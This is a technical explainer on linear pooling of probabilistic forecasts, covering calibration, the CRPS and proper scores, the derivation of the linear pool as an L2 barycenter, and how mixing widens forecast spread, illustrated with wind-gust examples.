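# Linear pooling of forecast distributions: the L2 barycenter and its effect on spread

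## What does it mean to average forecast distributions?

Linear pooling merges several probability forecasts of one quantity into a single forecast by taking a weighted average of the probabilities they give to each possible result. Meteorologists merge the output of different atmospheric models this way, epidemiologists merge disease projections, and economists merge the answers of survey respondents. *Multi‐Model Ensembles in Infectious Disease and Public Health* treats "probability averaging", "distributional mixture" and "linear opinion pool" as synonyms for the method, and weather forecasters mostly say "pooling". Another name, the L2 barycenter, comes from geometry and refers to the average that is closest, in a particular sense, to all the forecasts in it. When the forecasts disagree about where the quantity will fall, the pooled forecast is more spread out than the individual forecasts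 are on average. The extra spread can help or hurt, and most research on linear pooling is about when it does each.

### One forecast, three descriptions

A point forecast of tomorrow's strongest wind gust is a single number, such as 7 metres per second. A forecast distribution spreads probability over the possible speeds, so a user can read off the chance of a gust above 9, or a range that should contain the gust nine times out of ten. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, argue that forecasts should take this form because a forecast reduces uncertainty about the future but generally cannot remove it.

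There are three standard ways to write down such a distribution. The density is a curve whose area between two values equals the probability of a result between them. The cumulative distribution function, or CDF, gives the probability F(x) that the result is x or less, and it rises from 0 to 1 as x increases. The quantile function is the inverse of the CDF. Given a probability p, it returns the value that the result is at or below with probability p. The quantile at 0.5 is the median, and the quantiles at 0.05 and 0.95 are the ends of the central 90% interval.

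The normal distribution with mean 7 and variance 1, written N(7,1), can be described by its density, its CDF or its quantile function. The density peaks at 7 with a height of about 0.40. The CDF equals 0.50 at 7 and about 0.84 at 8. The quantile function equals 7 at level 0.5 and about 8.28 at level 0.9. Each function determines the other two, so for a single forecast the choice among them is a matter of convenience.

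Wu and Griffin (2026), in *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions*, point out that a weighted average of CDFs gives the same distribution as a weighted average of densities, whereas an average of quantile functions gives a different and sharper one. *Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty* describes averaging CDFs as averaging heights (the cumulative probability at each value) and averaging quantile functions as averaging positions (the value at each probability level).

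### The linear pool

Suppose there are n forecast distributions for the same quantity, the components, with CDFs F₁, …, Fₙ. Give each component a weight wᵢ, with no weight below zero and all the weights adding up to 1. The linear pool is the distribution with the CDF

F(x) = w₁F₁(x) + w₂F₂(x) + … + wₙFₙ(x).

The conditions on the weights guarantee that F is a proper CDF, one that never decreases and approaches 1. Differentiating both sides gives the same formula for the densities, so averaging densities is equivalent to averaging CDFs.

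The formula describes a mixture. You can draw from it by picking one component at random, with the weights as probabilities, and then drawing a value from that component. The probability of getting a value of x or less is the probability of picking component i times Fᵢ(x), summed over the components, which is F(x). The pool's uncertainty therefore combines the uncertainty within each forecast with the uncertainty about which forecast to believe.

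Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022), in *Forecast combinations*, trace the idea back at least to Stone (1961). Stone considered a group that must make a joint decision and whose members agree on how much they value each possible result but not on how probable it is. Stone's rule was to average the members' densities with chosen weights and take the decision that is best under the average. Equal weights give every member the same influence. Winkler (1968) and Zarnowitz (1969) applied the method to forecasting, and by the time of Gneiting and Ranjan's *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011), it was the most common way to combine forecast distributions. The US Survey of Professional Forecasters publishes an equal-weight pool of its respondents' histograms for inflation and GDP growth. Bayesian model averaging is also a linear pool, with each model weighted by the probability, given past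 data, that it is the true one. Equal weights are hard to beat in practice, and Wang and colleagues think an important reason is that nobody has to estimate them.

A small example makes the operation concrete. Schulz and Lerch (2022), in *Aggregating distribution forecasts from deep ensembles*, illustrate their methods with two normal forecasts, N(7,1) and N(10,1). Their own application is wind gusts, so it is natural to read the numbers as metres per second. With equal weights the mixture has this density:

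f(x) = ½ · (density of N(7,1) at x) + ½ · (density of N(10,1) at x).

The mixture has two peaks, one very near 7 and one very near 10, each about 0.20 high, with a dip to 0.13 at 8.5. Its mean is 8.5, the average of the two component means. The mean of any linear pool is likewise the weighted average of its components' means. Here the mean is at the bottom of the dip, so the guess that minimizes expected squared error is a value that neither forecaster considered especially likely.

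Probabilities of events average in the same way. The first forecast gives a gust above 9 a probability of 2.3%, the second gives it 84.1%, and the mixture gives it 43.2%. If all the components give an event the same probability, the mixture does too, a property statisticians call unanimity. For example, both forecasts give a gust between 8 and 9 a probability of 13.6%, one from its right flank and the other from its left, so the mixture also gives it 13.6%.

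The mixture is easy to confuse with the distribution of an average. If we draw one gust from each forecast independently and average the two draws, the result follows N(8.5, 0.5), which has a single peak and is narrower than either forecast. That distribution would be right if tomorrow's gust were the mean of two independent gusts. The mixture applies when there is one gust with two forecasts, and we can't tell which forecast is better.

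### Pooling the members of weather ensembles

Many forecasts come as lists of scenarios, without a formula for the distribution. A weather ensemble, for example, is a set of runs, called members, of one atmospheric model from slightly different starting conditions. Forecasters with ensembles from several models very often combine them by putting all the members on one list. This is equivalent to taking a weighted average of the models' forecast distributions.

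Averaging the CDFs of several ensembles is the same as pooling their members into one weighted list, as Le Coz, Tantet and colleagues (2026) explain in *A barycenter-based approach for the multi-model ensembling of subseasonal forecasts*. They treat an ensemble with N members as a discrete distribution that places probability 1/N on each member's value, so its CDF has a step of height 1/N at each member. The weighted average of several such CDFs has a step at every member of every ensemble, and the height of each step is the model's weight divided by the size of that model's ensemble.

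In their illustration, one ensemble has 10 members, another has 15, and each model gets a weight of ½. Each member of the first ensemble therefore has a weight of 0.05, and each member of the second has 0.033. Concatenating the two lists and counting all 25 members equally would give each one 0.04. That is also a linear pool, but its model weights are 0.4 and 0.6, so the model with more runs has more influence whether or not it is more accurate.

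The usual justification for concatenation is that all the members are independent samples from one distribution, but Le Coz and colleagues note that this rarely holds across different models. Treating the list as a mixture removes the need for this assumption, because the components of a mixture can differ. Concatenation also leaves each member unchanged. In the Le Coz study, a member is a series of values over several weeks, so every series in the pool is still one that a model generated from its own physics.

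### Calibration and sharpness

Judging a forecast distribution is harder than judging a single-number forecast, because the forecast is a curve and the outcome is a single value. Gneiting and colleagues consider two properties, calibration and sharpness. Calibration is statistical agreement between the forecasts and the outcomes, so events with a forecast probability of 30% should happen about 30% of the time. Sharpness is how concentrated the forecasts are. It depends only on the forecasts and can be measured by the width of the prediction intervals. Their goal is to make forecasts as sharp as possible subject to calibration. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) notes that a calibrated forecast without sharpness can be uninformative, and a sharp forecast without calibration is not trustworthy.

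The standard check of calibration uses the probability integral transform, or PIT, which is the value of the forecast CDF at the outcome, F(y). If the gust turns out to be 7, the PIT is 0.50 under N(7,1), about 0.001 under N(10,1) and 0.25 under their mixture. A single PIT value is little evidence about calibration, but over many forecasts the values should spread evenly between 0 and 1. This is because when the outcome follows a continuous F, F(y) is at most p exactly when y lies at or below the p-quantile, which happens with probability p by definition.

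So forecasters collect the PIT values of many past forecasts in a histogram and look at its shape:

- A U shape points to forecasts that are too narrow (underdispersed, or overconfident), because too many outcomes land in the tails, where F(y) is near 0 or 1.
- A hump in the middle points to forecasts that are too wide (overdispersed, or underconfident).
- A slope from one side to the other points to bias.

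Even moderate errors in spread have a large effect on the histogram. If the outcomes are normal with standard deviation 1, and the forecasts are normal with the right centre but standard deviation 2, about 82% of the PIT values fall in the middle half of the histogram instead of 50%. If the two standard deviations are swapped, only about 26% fall there. Gneiting and Ranjan make the visual check precise by calling a forecast overdispersed if the variance of its PIT is below 1/12 (about 0.083), the variance of a uniform distribution, and underdispersed if it is above. In this example, the PIT variance is 0.032 for the too-wide forecasts and 0.148 for the too-narrow ones.

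Uniform PIT values, which give a flat histogram, are necessary for ideal forecasts but not sufficient, as Gneiting and colleagues show with a simulation of 10,000 rounds. In each round, a mean μ is drawn from N(0,1) and the outcome is then drawn from N(μ,1). An ideal forecaster knows μ and issues N(μ,1). A climatological forecaster knows only the long-run record and always issues N(0,2). Both have flat histograms, and the 90% intervals of both contain the outcome about 90% of the time, but the ideal forecaster's intervals are narrower, with an average width of 3.29 against 4.65. A third forecaster, taken from an earlier example by Hamill, issues N(μ+½, 1), N(μ−½, 1) or N(μ, 1.69), each a third of the time. Every one of these forecasts is wrong, but the errors to the left, to the right and in width offset each other almost perfectly, so the histogram is nearly flat.

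### The CRPS and proper scores

To rank forecasts, people want one number that takes both calibration and sharpness into account. A scoring rule supplies it: a function that assigns a penalty to each pair of forecast and outcome. The most popular one in meteorology for quantities on a continuous scale is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. For a forecast with CDF F and an outcome y it is

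CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx,

where the integral runs over all real x, and 1{y ≤ x} equals 1 if the outcome is x or less and 0 otherwise. As a function of x, that second term is a step from 0 to 1 at the outcome. It is the CDF of a forecaster who knew the outcome in advance. The CRPS therefore measures how far the forecast CDF is from the perfect one, by squaring the gap at each x and adding up. Lower is better, and zero is possible only for a forecast that puts all its probability on the value that occurs.

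An equivalent formula is often easier to compute: CRPS(F, y) = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|, where X and X′ are two independent draws from the forecast. For an ensemble, this is the average distance of the members from the outcome, minus half the average distance between members. If the gust is 7, N(7,1) has a CRPS of 0.80 − 0.56, or about 0.23. N(10,1) has a CRPS of 2.44, and the equal-weight mixture has one of 0.86. A point forecast has no spread, so its CRPS is just the absolute error, and a flat prediction of 10 would score 3. The CRPS has the same units as the forecast quantity, here metres per second.

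The CRPS is also a proper score. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, explain the idea through a forecaster who wants the smallest expected penalty. Let S(F, G) be the expected penalty of the forecast F when outcomes come from the distribution G. The score is proper if S(G, G) ≤ S(F, G) for every F and G, and strictly proper if equality holds only when F equals G. Under a strictly proper score, a forecaster who believes G minimizes the expected penalty only by reporting G.

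Some reasonable-looking penalties encourage forecasters to misreport their beliefs. Suppose a forecaster believes that rain has a 70% chance, reports a probability p, and is penalized by the absolute difference between p and the outcome (1 for rain, 0 for none). The expected penalty is 0.7(1 − p) + 0.3p, which falls as p rises, so the best report is 100%. If the penalty is the squared difference instead, its expected value is 0.7(1 − p)² + 0.3p², which is smallest at p = 0.7. This squared penalty is the Brier score, from 1950. The CRPS is the Brier score for the event "the result is x or less", integrated over every threshold x.

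In the simulation with 10,000 rounds, the average CRPS was 0.56 for the ideal forecaster, 0.61 for Hamill's forecaster and 0.78 for the climatological forecaster, so the CRPS distinguished three forecasters that the PIT histogram could not. Propriety guarantees only that the true distribution scores best in the long run. Waghmare and Ziegel warn that two proper scores can rank the same imperfect forecasts differently, and the logarithmic score (minus the logarithm of the forecast density at the outcome) is much more sensitive than the CRPS to outcomes far in the tails. Some authors, including Wu and Griffin, define scores as rewards, so that higher values are better. The CRPS formula looks the same either way, and it is a squared L2 distance between the CDFs of the forecast and the outcome.

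## Why is the linear pool an L2 barycenter?

The squared L2 distance behind the CRPS also measures how far apart two forecasts are. Under this distance, the linear pool is the distribution in the middle of a group of forecasts.

The ordinary average minimizes a weighted sum of squared distances. For two equally weighted point forecasts of tomorrow's gust, 7 and 10, the sum is ½(g − 7)² + ½(g − 10)². It equals 4.5 at g = 7 and 2.5 at g = 8, and reaches its minimum of 2.25 at g = 8.5, the mean. With unequal weights, the minimizer is the weighted mean. We can therefore define an average by what it minimizes, and this definition also covers objects we don't know how to add, provided there is a distance between them.

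Statisticians call such an average a barycenter or Fréchet mean. Le Coz and colleagues use it for forecasts. Given distributions μ₁, …, μ_K with weights λ₁, …, λ_K, the barycenter is the distribution μ that minimizes

λ₁ d(μ₁, μ)² + … + λ_K d(μ_K, μ)².

The user chooses the distance d, and different choices can give very different averages of the same forecasts. For example, the Wasserstein distance leads to quantile averaging.

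### Completing the square

The squared L2 distance between two functions is ‖f − g‖² = ∫ (f(x) − g(x))² dx. This is the square of the ordinary straight-line distance, with one coordinate for every value of x. The corresponding inner product, ⟨f, g⟩ = ∫ f(x)g(x) dx, works like the dot product of two vectors.

Let f₁, …, fₙ be the densities of the components, w₁, …, wₙ their weights, and f̄ = Σ wᵢfᵢ the linear pool. For any candidate g, split the gap between g and fᵢ at f̄, so that g − fᵢ = (g − f̄) + (f̄ − fᵢ), and expand the square:

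‖g − fᵢ‖² = ‖g − f̄‖² + 2⟨g − f̄, f̄ − fᵢ⟩ + ‖f̄ − fᵢ‖².

Now multiply by wᵢ and add up over the components. The weights sum to 1, so ‖g − f̄‖² comes through unchanged. The middle terms add up to 2⟨g − f̄, Σ wᵢ(f̄ − fᵢ)⟩, and this is zero, because Σ wᵢfᵢ is f̄ itself. What remains is

Σ wᵢ‖g − fᵢ‖² = ‖g − f̄‖² + Σ wᵢ‖fᵢ − f̄‖².

Only the term ‖g − f̄‖² depends on the candidate g. It is zero when g = f̄ and positive for every other distribution, so the linear pool is the unique barycenter.

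We minimized over all functions with a finite squared integral, including ones that take negative values or don't integrate to 1. We didn't need to restrict the search to densities, because the minimizer, the linear pool, is a density anyway. The integral can also be minimized separately at each x, by choosing the height g(x) with the smallest weighted sum of squared distances to the heights f₁(x), …, fₙ(x). This is the same kind of problem as the earlier one with 7 and 10.

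The other term on the right, Σ wᵢ‖fᵢ − f̄‖², is the part of the distance that no single distribution can remove. It is zero only if all the components with positive weight are identical. This remaining distance is the disagreement, D. We can also compute it without the pool. Put g = fⱼ into the identity, multiply by wⱼ and add up over j. The right-hand side becomes D + D, so

D = Σ wᵢwⱼ‖fᵢ − fⱼ‖², summed over all pairs i < j.

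For two components with equal weights, D is a quarter of the squared distance between them. For the two point forecasts, D is 3²/4 = 2.25.

### Densities or CDFs

Every step of the derivation also works with CDFs in place of densities. The squared distance is then ∫ (F(x) − G(x))² dx, the Cramér distance, and the minimizer is F̄ = Σ wᵢFᵢ. Averaging CDFs is equivalent to averaging densities, so F̄ is the CDF of f̄. The two distances have the same barycenter. (A CDF by itself has an infinite squared integral, because it stays near 1 all the way to the right. The derivation uses only differences between CDFs, and those are harmless if the forecasts have finite means.)

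The distances themselves are far from the same. Here are four candidates for the middle of the gust forecasts N(7,1) and N(10,1), with equal weights:

| Candidate | Average Cramér distance to the two forecasts | Average squared L2 distance between densities |
|---|---|---|
| The mixture | 0.472 | 0.126 |
| N(8.5, 3.25), with the mixture's mean and variance | 0.481 | 0.142 |
| N(8.5, 1) | 0.581 | 0.243 |
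| N(7, 1), one of the two forecasts | 0.944 | 0.252 |

The mixture necessarily has the smallest value in both columns. By the density distance, N(8.5,1) is hardly more central than N(7,1), which gives one forecaster no weight, but by the Cramér distance it is much more central.

The density distance depends mostly on how much the curves overlap. If the second forecast moves from N(10,1) to N(20,1), the squared density distance rises only from 0.505 to 0.564, and it can never go higher however far the forecast moves. The Cramér distance rises from 1.89 to 11.87, because one CDF is near 1 and the other near 0 over the whole gap between the forecasts, which is now wider. Le Coz and colleagues call the L2 distance "vertical" because it does not depend on how far apart non-overlapping distributions are, which is true for densities but not for CDFs.

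So the name "L2 barycenter" determines the mixture but not D, and a value of D means little unless we know which distance produced it. In the gust example, D is 0.472 metres per second under the Cramér distance and 0.126 under the density distance, in units of one over metres per second, which few people would find easy to interpret. If we compare only the means, D is 2.25.

### Ensembles have no density

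The density version does not cover weather ensembles, because an ensemble is a set of point masses and a point mass has no density in the ordinary sense. We can approximate a point mass by a box of width ε and height 1/ε, which has area 1. The integral of its square is (1/ε)² · ε = 1/ε, which grows without limit as the box narrows. The squared L2 norm of a point mass is therefore infinite, and comparing sums of infinite distances is meaningless.

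Le Coz and colleagues define the L2 distance as an integral over densities and derive the barycenter Σ λₖμₖ from it. They then apply the formula to point masses, without discussing this step, and get the familiar weighted list of members. They add that Bayesian model averaging is also an L2 barycenter, with its own choice of weights. Bayesian model averaging first assumes a shape for each model's distribution, while they average the raw ensembles. Their formula is right, and there are two ways to justify it properly.

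One is to restrict the possible outcomes to a finite list. A forecast is then a vector of probabilities, the squared distance is Σ (pⱼ − qⱼ)², and the algebra above works with sums in place of integrals. This fits an example from Le Coz and colleagues, who put the distance between two N-member ensembles with no member in common at 2/N, the sum of the squared probabilities. The drawback is that the distance doesn't depend on how far apart the outcomes are, so an ensemble at 7 is as far from one at 7.1 as from one at 100.

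The other option is to compare CDFs. An ensemble's CDF is a step function, and the integral of the squared difference between two such CDFs is finite. The CDFs of the point forecasts 7 and 10 differ by 1 over a stretch of length 3, so their Cramér distance is 3. The mixture that puts half its probability on each value has an average distance of 0.75 to the two forecasts, while a point mass at 8.5 has an average distance of 1.5. Under the Cramér distance, the average of the two forecasts is this mixture.

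Le Coz and colleagues prove the CDF version for two forecasts in an appendix, where they call the distance the energy distance. This is the only argument they give that covers point masses.

However, the one-dimensional argument does not quite cover their application. Each member of their ensembles is a series of four weekly values, so the outcome is a point in four dimensions, and the argument applies only to each week separately. To average whole series, we need a distance between distributions of vectors.

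### From one variable to many

Section 1's formula for the CRPS, E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|, contains nothing but distances between pairs of values. Krüger (2026), in *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool*, works with the whole family of scores that result from replacing |x − x′| by some other function L(x, x′):

S(F, y) = E L(X, y) − ½ E L(X, X′).

These are the kernel scores. The function L must be symmetric and non-negative, and zero when its two arguments are equal. It must also be negative definite, which means that for any outcomes x₁, …, x_m and any numbers c₁, …, c_m that sum to zero,

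Σⱼ Σₗ cⱼcₗ L(xⱼ, xₗ) ≤ 0.

This condition looks obscure, but the cⱼ are simply the differences between two lists of probabilities, and the inequality guarantees that the distance between two forecasts never comes out negative. That distance, the divergence of the score, is

d(F, G) = E L(X, Y) − ½ E L(X, X′) − ½ E L(Y, Y′),

with X and X′ drawn from F, and Y and Y′ from G, all independently. It is the typical difference between a draw from F and a draw from G, minus the typical differences within each forecast. If L is the absolute difference, d is the Cramér distance. If L is the squared difference, the score is the squared error of the mean and d is the squared difference between the two means. The Brier score for unordered categories is also in the family, with L equal to 1 for different categories and 0 for the same one. For vectors, the natural choice of L is the straight-line distance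 between them, which gives the energy score.

Krüger proves that for every kernel score the linear pool minimizes the weighted average divergence to its components, on the condition that the set of possible outcomes is finite. Write the forecasts as probability vectors, let p be the pool and h any rival, and set cⱼ = hⱼ − pⱼ. The average divergence from h exceeds the average divergence from p by

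−½ Σⱼ Σₗ cⱼcₗ L(xⱼ, xₗ).

Both h and p sum to 1, so the cⱼ sum to zero, and the condition on L then makes the excess at least zero. The excess is the divergence between h and the pool, and it takes the place of ‖g − f̄‖² in the completed square.

Krüger considers the finite-outcome condition "not very restrictive from an applied perspective", because many forecasting models issue samples and the list of outcomes can be as long as we like. For the four-week series, the list could contain every member of every ensemble, plus any number of other series.

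Allen, Ginsbourger and Ziegel (2024), in *Efficient pooling of predictions via kernel embeddings*, represent each distribution by a function in a Hilbert space, a space with an inner product in which the geometry of ordinary vectors still holds. A mixture is represented by the weighted average of its components' representations, and the divergence of a kernel score is half the squared distance between two representations. The derivation needs nothing else, so we can complete the square as before on any outcome space where such a representation exists, including spaces of curves or graphs. Allen and colleagues use this geometry to choose the weights, which the barycenter argument takes as given. They show that the average score of a pool over past data is a quadratic, bowl-shaped function of the weights, so standard software can find the best ones efficiently.

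Krüger's theorem establishes that the pool is a minimizer, but for some kernel scores it isn't the only one. Under squared error, the divergence between two forecasts depends only on their means, so every distribution with mean 8.5 is a barycenter of the two gust forecasts. That includes the mixture, a point mass at 8.5 and a normal distribution with mean 8.5 and variance 100. For the pool to be the only minimizer, the divergence must be zero only between identical distributions.

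The energy distance has this property. Auricchio and Toscani (2025), in *Energy Distance and Evolution Problems*, give a formula for it in any number of dimensions as an integral of the squared difference between the distributions' Fourier transforms, with more weight on low frequencies. Two distributions with the same Fourier transform are identical, so the mixture is the only barycenter. The formula also shows that the energy distance is an L2 distance, with Fourier transforms in place of densities or CDFs.

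Auricchio and Toscani point out that in one dimension the energy distance is twice the Cramér distance, while Le Coz and colleagues define it without the factor of 2. Including the factor doesn't change the barycenter, but it doubles D, from 0.472 to 0.944 in the gust example.

The linear pool is also convenient for forecasts of several quantities. Suppose two models each forecast the gusts of the next four weeks jointly. With the linear pool, we get the same forecast for week 3 whether we pool the joint forecasts and read off week 3 or pool the two week 3 forecasts directly. Allen and colleagues cite a proof by Genest (1984) that no other way of combining forecasts has this property in general.

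### Two directions of the Kullback–Leibler divergence

The logarithmic score is the best-known proper score that is not a kernel score. Its divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

KL(F‖G) = ∫ f(x) log(f(x)/g(x)) dx,

which is the extra penalty, on average, for reporting G when outcomes come from F. The order of the arguments matters. Take the probabilities that the two forecasters give to a gust above 9, which are 2.3% and 84.1%. If the 2.3% is correct, reporting 84.1% costs an extra 1.69. If the 84.1% is correct, reporting 2.3% costs an extra 2.75, because the logarithmic score is very harsh on a forecaster who called a likely event nearly impossible.

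A barycenter under this divergence therefore depends on the order of the two arguments. The distribution G that minimizes Σ wᵢ KL(Fᵢ‖G) is the linear pool, as Krüger reports, citing Abbas (2009) and Pettigrew (2019). The distribution G that minimizes Σ wᵢ KL(G‖Fᵢ) is the logarithmic pool, whose density is proportional to the weighted geometric mean f₁^w₁ · … · fₙ^wₙ. For a gust above 9, the linear pool gives a probability of 43.2%, and the logarithmic pool of the two probabilities gives 26.0%.

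The logarithmic pool can give the same event different probabilities, depending on whether we pool the full densities or only the event's probabilities. Pooling the two full densities gives N(8.5,1), which puts the probability of a gust above 9 at 30.9%. Pooling only the probabilities of that event gives 26.0%. The linear pool gives 43.2% either way.

The two orders of the KL divergence treat zero probabilities differently. KL(Fᵢ‖G) is infinite if G gives zero probability to a result that forecaster i considers possible, so the minimizer, the linear pool, has to cover everything that any forecaster thinks possible and therefore tends to be broad. KL(G‖Fᵢ) is infinite if G gives positive probability to a result that forecaster i rules out, so the minimizer, the logarithmic pool, has to drop everything that any forecaster excludes.

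The linear pool's result holds for any proper score, not only the logarithmic score. As before, S(G, F) is the expected penalty of reporting G when outcomes come from F. Suppose that one of the forecasts is right, that forecast i is the right one with probability wᵢ, and that we have to issue a single report G. The outcome is then a draw from the mixture F̄, so the expected penalty Σ wᵢS(G, Fᵢ) equals S(G, F̄). Under any proper score, the expected penalty is lowest when we report the distribution that outcomes come from, so the best single report is F̄, the linear pool.

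Neyman and Roughgarden (2023) study the opposite direction, in which outcomes come from the pool G, and G is chosen to minimize the average extra penalty that the forecasters incur by reporting their own Fᵢ instead of G. They call the minimizer the quasi-arithmetic pool. It is the logarithmic pool for the logarithmic score and the linear pool for the Brier score. They prove that the quasi-arithmetic pool maximizes the guaranteed improvement over the forecasters' average score, whatever the outcome, and they motivate this quantity as the profit of an agent who subcontracts a forecasting job to a group of experts. In these terms, Krüger's theorem is that the quasi-arithmetic pool is the linear pool for every kernel score.

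They coincide because the divergence of a kernel score is symmetric, so the order of its arguments doesn't matter. Krüger counts this as an argument for kernel scores and regards sensitivity to the order as a drawback of the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Waghmare and Ziegel have shown that, under a technical assumption, kernel scores are the only proper scores with a symmetric divergence.

Symmetry isn't obviously an advantage, though, because the two directions are suited to different questions. Someone who believes that one of the forecasts is right, but doesn't know which, has a good reason to prefer the direction that leads to the linear pool. That belief is often implausible, because each forecaster usually knows part of the truth. The best forecast may then be one that no weighted average of theirs can equal.

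Symmetry doesn't single out the linear pool either. *Hellinger Multimodal Variational Autoencoders* (Vo and Valera, 2026) places the linear and logarithmic pools in one family of averages with a parameter α. The linear pool has α = 1, and the logarithmic pool is the limit as α goes to 0. At α = ½, the divergence that the average minimizes is symmetric and proportional to the squared Hellinger distance, which is the squared L2 distance between the square roots of the densities. The barycenter comes from averaging the square roots, squaring the result and rescaling it to have total probability 1. For a gust above 9 this gives 37.2%. The L2 distance between densities, CDFs or Fourier transforms gives the linear pool because the CDF or Fourier transform of a mixture is the mixture of the CDFs or Fourier transforms. This doesn't hold for nonlinear transformations such as the square root, so applying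 an L2 distance to them can give a different pool.

### What being central is worth

The derivation does not use the outcome. The linear pool is the distribution closest on average to the forecasts, even if they are all wrong in the same way. Krüger claims only that centrality is desirable if the combination is meant to represent a consensus. If the gust turns out to be 4, N(7,1) has a CRPS of 2.44 and the mixture has one of 3.46, because the mixture is halfway between N(7,1) and a forecast that was even further off. Centrality also depends on which forecasts are included. If nine of ten equally weighted forecasts are copies of the same model, that model has nine-tenths of the weight in the barycenter.

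As a referee of Le Coz and colleagues pointed out, forecasters started pooling because they assumed that all members were independent samples from one distribution, not because the pool is central. Interpreting the pool as a barycenter gives a second justification, which still holds when the models differ. This justification is weaker because it depends on the choice of distance instead of an assumption about the members, and a different distance gives a different average with an equal claim to being central.

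The CRPS is also built on the Cramér distance, so Le Coz and colleagues expect the L2 barycenter to do well on the CRPS. But in their weather experiment, it scored about the same on average as a barycenter based on the Wasserstein distance.

The Cramér distance can also give relatively little weight to differences in spread, which matters for the width of the pool. Resin, Wolffram and colleagues (2024), in *Shift-Dispersion Decompositions of Wasserstein and Cramér Distances*, split the distance between two distributions into a part due to different locations and a part due to different spreads. They prove that for two normal distributions, spread never accounts for a larger share of the Cramér distance than of the area between the CDFs, ∫ |F(x) − G(x)| dx, which is the same integral without the square. For example, N(7,1) and N(8,4) differ by 1 in both mean and standard deviation. By the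 paper's formulas, spread accounts for 68% of the area between their CDFs but only 34% of their Cramér distance.

We can also see this by finding the error in location that is equivalent to an error in spread. N(7,4) has the right centre but twice the standard deviation of N(7,1). Its Cramér distance from N(7,1) is 0.092, the same as for a forecast with the right spread whose centre is off by 0.57. If we use the area between the CDFs as the distance instead, the equivalent error in the centre is 0.80.

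Resin and colleagues found the same pattern in real data when they reran an evaluation of 29 climate models. The evaluation compared simulated and observed distributions of monthly maximum temperatures in European summers from 1979 to 2005, over 136 grid cells. The simulated temperatures were consistently more spread out. For some models this excess spread made up a substantial part of the area between the CDFs, but it was largely negligible in the Cramér distance. The theorem covers only normal distributions, and Resin and colleagues construct a symmetric counterexample, though they consider such cases rare.

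In the gust example, the mixture has a standard deviation of 1.80 and an average Cramér distance of 0.472 to the two forecasts. A normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation has an average distance of 0.481, even though it has one peak and the mixture has two. Widening that normal distribution to a standard deviation of 2.45 raises the average distance only to 0.495, about 5% above the mixture's minimum. Distributions with quite different widths can therefore be almost equally close to the two forecasts on average, so the mixture's minimum distance is very weak evidence that its width is right.

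## How much wider is the mixture than the forecasts in it?

The mixture of N(7,1) and N(10,1) has a standard deviation of 1.80, while each forecast has a standard deviation of 1. All of the extra width comes from the gap between the two means.

### The variance of the mixture

Let component i have mean μᵢ and variance σᵢ². A draw from the mixture is a draw from component i with probability wᵢ, so any expected value under the mixture is the weighted average of the expected values under the components. The mean is therefore μ̄ = Σ wᵢμᵢ. The expected square of a draw from component i is σᵢ² + μᵢ², and a variance is the expected square minus the squared mean. For the mixture this gives

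Σ wᵢ(σᵢ² + μᵢ²) − μ̄² = Σ wᵢσᵢ² + Σ wᵢ(μᵢ − μ̄)².

The first term on the right is the weighted average of the components' variances, and the second is the weighted variance of their means. This formula is the law of total variance. In the gust example, the expected squares are 50 and 101, which average 75.5. Subtracting the squared mean, 8.5² = 72.25, leaves a variance of 3.25, which is the sum of the average variance, 1, and the variance of the means, 2.25.

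Wallis (2005), in *Combining Density and Interval Forecasts*, proposed the mixture as the statistical model for a combined forecast and described what it implies for measures of uncertainty and disagreement. According to Knüppel and Krüger, in *Forecast uncertainty, disagreement, and the linear pool*, the formula for general weights was already a standard fact about mixtures. They also give the version for two forecasts, in which the second term, w(1 − w)(μ₁ − μ₂)², is largest at equal weights. For the gust forecasts, this term falls from 2.25 at equal weights to 0.81 when one forecast has 90% of the weight.

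The gap between the means enters as a square, so small disagreements add very little width and large ones soon dominate. Here is the mixture of two equally weighted normal forecasts with variance 1, for several gaps:

| Gap between the means | Variance | Standard deviation | Width of the central 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 3.92 |
| 1 | 1.25 | 1.12 | 4.36 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.41 | 5.29 |
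| 3 | 3.25 | 1.80 | 6.29 |
| 6 | 10 | 3.16 | 9.29 |

With a gap of 3, the mixture's 95% interval runs from 5.36 to 11.64. Almost all the probability in the lower tail comes from N(7,1), which has half the weight, so the mixture's 2.5% quantile is about the 5% quantile of N(7,1), or 7 − 1.64. By the same reasoning, the upper end is about the 95% quantile of N(10,1), or 10 + 1.64.

The usual shortcut, the mean plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations, would give 4.97 to 12.03, about 12% too wide. The 1.96 multiplier is for a normal distribution, and the two-peaked mixture has more of its probability at moderate distances from the mean and less in the far tails than a normal distribution does.

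### Wider than the average forecast

The second term of the variance can't be negative, so the mixture's variance is at least the weighted average of the component variances. The two are equal only if all the components with positive weight have the same mean.

The mixture can have a smaller variance than the widest forecast in it. For two equally weighted forecasts, the mixture's variance exceeds the larger of the two variances only if the squared gap between the means is more than twice the difference between the variances. If the variances are 1 and 9, for example, the means must be more than 4 apart.

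Nor does the inequality extend to every interval. Take N(0,1) and N(0,9) with equal weights. The means agree, so the mixture's variance is exactly the average, 5. These are the half-widths of the central intervals:

| Coverage | N(0,1) | N(0,9) | Average of the two | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.67 | 2.02 | 1.35 | 1.08 |
| 80% | 1.28 | 3.84 | 2.56 | 2.58 |
| 90% | 1.64 | 4.93 | 3.29 | 3.85 |
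| 95% | 1.96 | 5.88 | 3.92 | 4.93 |

The mixture's 50% interval is narrower than the average of the components' 50% intervals, but its 95% interval is wider than the average of their 95% intervals. The two widths are equal at a coverage very close to 80%.

N(0,1) puts most of its probability near zero and gives the mixture a tall peak. The mixture's 50% interval is ±1.08, which contains 72% of N(0,1) and 28% of N(0,9), an average of 50%. The tails come almost entirely from N(0,9), so an interval that leaves out 5% of the mixture has to leave out 10% of N(0,9). The mixture's 95% interval is therefore the 90% interval of N(0,9), ±4.93. A normal distribution with the same variance of 5 has a lower peak and thinner tails, with a 50% interval of ±1.51 and a 95% interval of ±4.38.

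Whether pooling widens a forecast depends on how you measure width. The mixture's variance is always at least the average variance of the forecasts in it, but its 50% interval can be narrower than their average 50% interval.

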